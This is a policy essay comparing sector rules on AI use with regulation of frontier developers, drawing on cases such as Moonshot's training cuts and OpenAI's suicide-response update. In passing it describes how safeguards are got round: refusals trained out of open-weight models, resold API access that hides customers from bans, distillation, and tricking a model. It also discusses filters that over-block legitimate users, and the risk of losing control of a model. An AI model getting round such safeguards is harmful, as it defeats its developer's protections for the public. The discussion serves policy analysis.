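ICML's ban on AI use by reviewers cut detectable use by only about a fifth, and journals' disclosure rules had no visible effect on AI writing. Danish employers' bans worked better, probably cutting chatbot use by between a third and two thirds.

Defenders of rules on use can answer that most of these rules were weak or barely enforced. The crowd workers faced no stated penalty, the cancer journals largely trusted their reviewers to comply, and most workers who use unapproved tools are not strictly prohibited from doing so. It is unfair to compare how a rule on use works in a busy hospital with how supporters of a rule on developers imagine it would work.

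That is a good objection to abandoning rules on use, but regulators need evidence to enforce those rules better, and a doctor's private chatbot account leaves almost none, unlike a banker's WhatsApp messages. A health regulator would also have to watch thousands of hospitals and clinics, whereas only a few dozen companies build the leading models.

The premise that sector rules often fail to change what people use doesn't apply to rules about results, which don't try to reduce use. American lawyers are free to use chatbots, and decisions about their invented or misused citations are still a very small share of litigation.

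### Whether that use does the harm

Most forbidden use probably harms almost nobody, as when a reviewer uses a banned tool to tidy three paragraphs or a clerk drafts a polite email with an unapproved one. The harm may come from a small careless group, or from people who would ignore any policy, and counting rule-breakers reveals little about either group.

The harms that dominate the debate over developers are different again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes about cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model. Law firms did not write their AI policies to prevent these harms. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the developer's offices before any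 doctor or lawyer could use the new model, so even perfect compliance with sector rules would not affect it.

Shadow AI is therefore mostly irrelevant to the question of regulating frontier models (the most capable ones). The stronger case for regulating them doesn't depend on what happens in hospitals.

### What a developer's rule can reach

Developers can influence much of how ordinary staff use AI tools. Employers see little of what staff do in private accounts, but companies such as OpenAI and Google run those accounts and can change what the chatbot does there overnight.

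People who want help with a crime have other ways to get it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking software that anyone can get, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These resellers obtain access to an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and sell it on, sometimes to people the developer would have turned away.

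A rival can also copy a stronger model's abilities by training its own system on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. The abilities may carry over without the safeguards. The routes defeat some safeguards more than others, as the table shows.

| How the person gets the model | Dangerous material removed from training | Refusals | Account checks and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Works | Work, unless the person tricks the model | Work |
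| Resold access | Works | Still work, because requests go to the same model | The developer sees the reseller's account, not the customer |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Works until someone trains the material back in | A skilled user can train them away | None |
| Copy made by distillation | Depends on the company that copied it | Depends on that company | Depends on that company |

Resale is therefore a smaller problem for a rule on developers than open weights are. A developer that spots a reseller can also close its account, though the customers can move to another reseller.

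Rules on developers only partly reach foreign companies. The EU's duties apply to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the European market, and the exemptions for open-source models don't extend to the most capable ones. But a foreign developer can distribute a model file without a sale, a local office or a contract, so a regulator in Brussels or Washington may have no one it can fine.

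These gaps matter most for people willing to go to some trouble. A nurse in a hurry opens the chatbot everyone knows, which is easier than running a leading open-weight model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, says its newest model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and even at half a byte each, they need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. Most people would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company, and a government could put legal duties on those companies too. But smaller open models do run on a laptop, and they keep improving.

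The premise therefore looks sound for careless users but is at best half true for determined ones, whom rules on use also fail to restrain.

### Preventing harm without seeing the setting

The best-known objection to regulating developers is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A persuasive email may have the same text whether it is meant for marketing or for fraud, so the model that writes it can't be used to distinguish the two. Whether the email is harmful depends on the sender's intentions and the recipient's situation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can misuse, and they think the main defences belong at later stages, such as email filters.

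Many of the harms that concern schools and law firms depend on circumstances the chatbot can't detect. A 15-year-old who wants to hand in an essay on *Macbeth* makes the same request as a teacher who wants a sample essay to discuss in class. Knowing the user's age wouldn't show whether the pupil is cheating, because some teachers let pupils practise with AI. When a lawyer pastes in a client's lowest acceptable settlement, the chatbot can't know whether the client agreed to share it. An invented citation does harm when a lawyer signs the filing without checking it.

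Developers can still make some of these harms rarer without making their tools worse for honest users. A chatbot could look up every case before citing it, and a developer could keep consumer conversations out of its training data unless the user opts in. Neither change requires the developer to know whether the user is a lawyer. Even with both changes, a lawyer would still have to read the judgment, and any confidential information typed into the chatbot would still have left the firm.

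Some other requests, such as those for help making a pathogen, are suspicious in themselves, so a developer can refuse them with little context. Amodei relies on cases like these when he writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

Cyberattacks are a harder case than he suggests. Security staff attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses, so a request to break into a server can look the same whether it comes from them or from an attacker. The NCSC notes that attackers are now using frameworks designed for this legitimate testing.

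### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a rare case in which someone has measured what a developer can do about this. An open-weight developer can't ban an account later, so Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

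| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro make a good comparison because Moonshot built both and the main intended difference is the missing material. Removing it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the release still gave the public a much better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model.

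Moonshot's reduction may have protected nobody, since an attacker who wants the most capable free model can just as easily download DeepSeek's. It would have been more effective if DeepSeek and the other open-weight developers had made similar cuts. That is the usual argument for a law over a voluntary measure, but an American or European law would have trouble binding all of these developers.

It's also unclear why the cut did so little. A model that is very good at programming probably learns most of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code. If so, a developer would have to make the model worse at programming to make it much worse at hacking, and few customers would want that.

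### Conversations about mental health

Developers have achieved much more where the harm comes from the chatbot's own reply. The Illinois therapy law places no duties on a general-purpose chatbot that someone happens to confide in, but OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT apply to those conversations in Illinois and elsewhere.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI described an update made with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 80% in those where the user seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, compared with 77% before the update.

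Of the more than 800 million weekly users at the time, about 0.15%, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A state licensing board could not have reached that many people with a rule for therapists.

An obvious weakness of the evidence is that OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the test conversations and did the grading. The clinicians it consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, so part of any measured improvement depends on whose judgement the company adopted. Nobody has measured whether better replies lead to fewer suicides.

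By contrast, *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. The group used the API instead of the ChatGPT app and tested before the October update, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, but it does suggest that a new model can be worse than the one it replaces. All these figures are more than a year old and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced, so each new release needs another test, ideally one the developer didn't design.

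The Illinois law has had some effect on the companies it covers. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity. A person whose app stops working may turn to ChatGPT instead. Whether that person is better off depends on how good ChatGPT's replies are, so the law's effect on users depends partly on a standard that OpenAI sets for itself.

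### The cost to people who mean no harm

Safeguards also stop legitimate users, and the rarer harmful users are, the more legitimate ones are stopped for each harmful one. Suppose a chatbot gets a million questions about dangerous bacteria, and ten come from people who intend to hurt someone. A filter that blocks 80% of the harmful questions and only 1% of the others will block eight harmful questions and about 10,000 from students, doctors and researchers. Many people would accept that trade to prevent an epidemic, but few would accept it to prevent eight pupils from cheating, especially as those pupils could use another chatbot.

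The other cost is financial. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already on top. His reasoning, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that a large lab can spread the fixed costs of audits and assessments over one family of models, but those costs would be ruinous for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

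Lawmakers can address much of this with a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices would fall far below both thresholds.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose that the law target companies instead of models, for example by how much a company spends on AI research and development, a test that start-ups would not meet. A threshold based on training operations goes out of date as methods improve, and much of the risk comes from what a company does internally, such as how it protects its secrets or uses an unreleased model.

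However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and adapt until few safeguards are left. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks exempts some of these models, so the easier the burden on developers is to accept, the less AI use the rule covers. The case for regulating developers needs both an acceptable burden and broad coverage, which may not be possible for open-weight models.

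### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI spreads through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. That gives hospitals, courts and banks time to adapt their own rules. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at noticing and absorbing harm, to policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands. Concentrating the models this way could itself be dangerous, because a failure at one of those few companies would affect everybody.

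The NCSC's findings lend them some support. The weaknesses that the AI-assisted attackers exploit are not new, and the AI agents' tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency therefore addressed its advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, to the organisations under attack. A company that patches its software promptly is safer whether the attacker is using Claude, Kimi or no AI at all.

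The pace of change weakens the case for relying on resilience, because misuse may spread before defences are in place. Attackers have adopted AI agents within months, while NHS England took seven months to open a register of suppliers after warning about AI note-takers.

The American government's position is close to theirs in form. In March the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely instead on industry-led standards and existing regulators with expertise in their sectors. Under its recommendations, states could not regulate AI development or punish a developer because a third party broke the law with its model.

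That is a defensible division of labour. The Food and Drug Administration knows more about medical devices than a new AI agency would, and a state attorney general can already prosecute a fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot. But this approach depends on sector rules that work, and the framework adds little to help them. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the framework contains little on enforcement and proposes no specific penalties. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it also isn't binding.

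The White House would also limit some rules on use, saying states should not unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. A licensed therapist may lawfully counsel clients, so depending on how it interprets "unduly", a court might conclude that Illinois can't restrict how that therapist uses AI. States could still set rules for their own use of AI, including in policing and public education.

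Even this framework would regulate developers, by requiring that AI services likely to be used by children have features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. No school or employer can supervise a teenager talking to a chatbot at night, so the duty has to fall on the company.

### The case for regulating frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, made an earlier version of this case. It argued that ordinary product regulation would fall short because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and abilities spread quickly once one company has them. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to a regulator, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. The last of these reasons fits the open models and resold access in this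 autumn's attacks fairly well, but such rapid spread also makes it hard for a regulator to act in time.

Lawmakers have so far adopted the lighter parts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require developers to get a licence. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August.

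Amodei wants much more than either. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, the limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen report that this would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

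His best argument for a law is that restraint by one company is expensive and easy for others to exploit. Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, but its rivals don't have to do the same. OpenAI's leaders have made a related proposal for shared limits that labs could exceed only after proving that their safeguards work.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, and some people who want regulation share the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives Amodei an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't make the rules wrong. A 60-day wait would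 burden the leading lab more than a start-up, while audits would burden the start-up more, so the charge fits audits much better than the wait.

Congress has drafted several AI bills but has not passed a law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which one safety group said did too little about advanced AI. The proposal would pause state laws on AI development, so SB 53 would be an obvious target (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Senate negotiators have since drafted a stronger bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

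At the federal level there is a voluntary accord, which the White House published on 29 September. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. The accord is in effect a rule on developers, and it has the same weakness as the 2023 request to crowd workers, because the people who made the promise also check whether it is kept.

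### What the laws on developers have produced so far

Nobody has measured how much of the behavior a rule on developers targets continues after the rule takes effect. Researchers have compared reviewers with and without a ban on AI tools, but nobody has compared AI companies with and without California's SB 53. Such a comparison would be weak because there are only a handful of companies and they differ greatly.

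The first official figures from California are due in 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an anonymized annual summary of the incidents that companies report. Those figures will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. The rising count of lawyers' invented citations is ambiguous in the same way.

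In August 2025, the European Commission listed the companies that had accepted its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta had refused, and xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. The list suggests which developers would cooperate willingly with a regulator, but it shows little about what they do after signing. Not signing isn't a violation, since companies can meet the law's requirements in other ways.

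There is little evidence that rules on developers work better than rules on use. A developer's decision does change a product for all its users, but supporters of developer rules can't yet show how often a law causes a developer to make a decision it wouldn't have made anyway. OpenAI and Moonshot both announced their changes as their own choices, with no regulator ordering them.

### Dividing the work by type of harm

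A third position is to give each duty to whoever can recognise the harm and act on it, instead of deciding which kind of rule is better overall. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this in law, with separate duties for providers and deployers. The table applies this approach to the harms discussed here, but the placements are judgements, and others might reasonably choose differently.

| Harm | Who can recognise it | Who should carry the main duty | Where that leaves a gap |
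|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a pathogen | The developer, from the request | Developer | Open-weight models |
| A break-in with an AI agent | The organisation under attack, and sometimes the developer | Both | Attackers and honest testers ask for the same things |
| A harmful reply to a suicidal person | The developer, from the conversation | Developer | Few outsiders can check the replies |
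| A client's secrets in a private account | The law firm | Law firm, with the developer setting safe defaults | Private phones |
| An invented citation | The opposing lawyer or the judge | The lawyer who signs | Work that nobody else reads closely |
| A pupil's AI-written essay | The teacher | School | Homework |
| A model that builds its successor with too little oversight | The developer and any evaluators inside it | Developer | Labs in other countries |

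Supporters of the other two positions already accept some of this. The White House wants duties on chatbots that children use, and none of Amodei's five principles concerns how a hospital or a school uses AI. They disagree most about cyberattacks and other crimes where the request is ambiguous, and about how dangerous a model is when no user misuses it.

Dividing duties makes it easier for each party to blame the other. The Royal College of Physicians already expects clinicians to bear more of the responsibility for AI note-takers' mistakes. A developer that can point to a hospital's policy has less reason to fix its product. To prevent this, a law could state which duties the developer keeps regardless of what the customer does, as the EU does for the makers of general-purpose models.

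People using a chatbot at home on their own account have no employer, court or school to supervise them. The EU's definition of a deployer excludes them, and a sector rule can't help them because they don't belong to a sector. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain at home depends almost entirely on what the developer did beforehand, even if every nearby hospital has a good AI policy and follows it.
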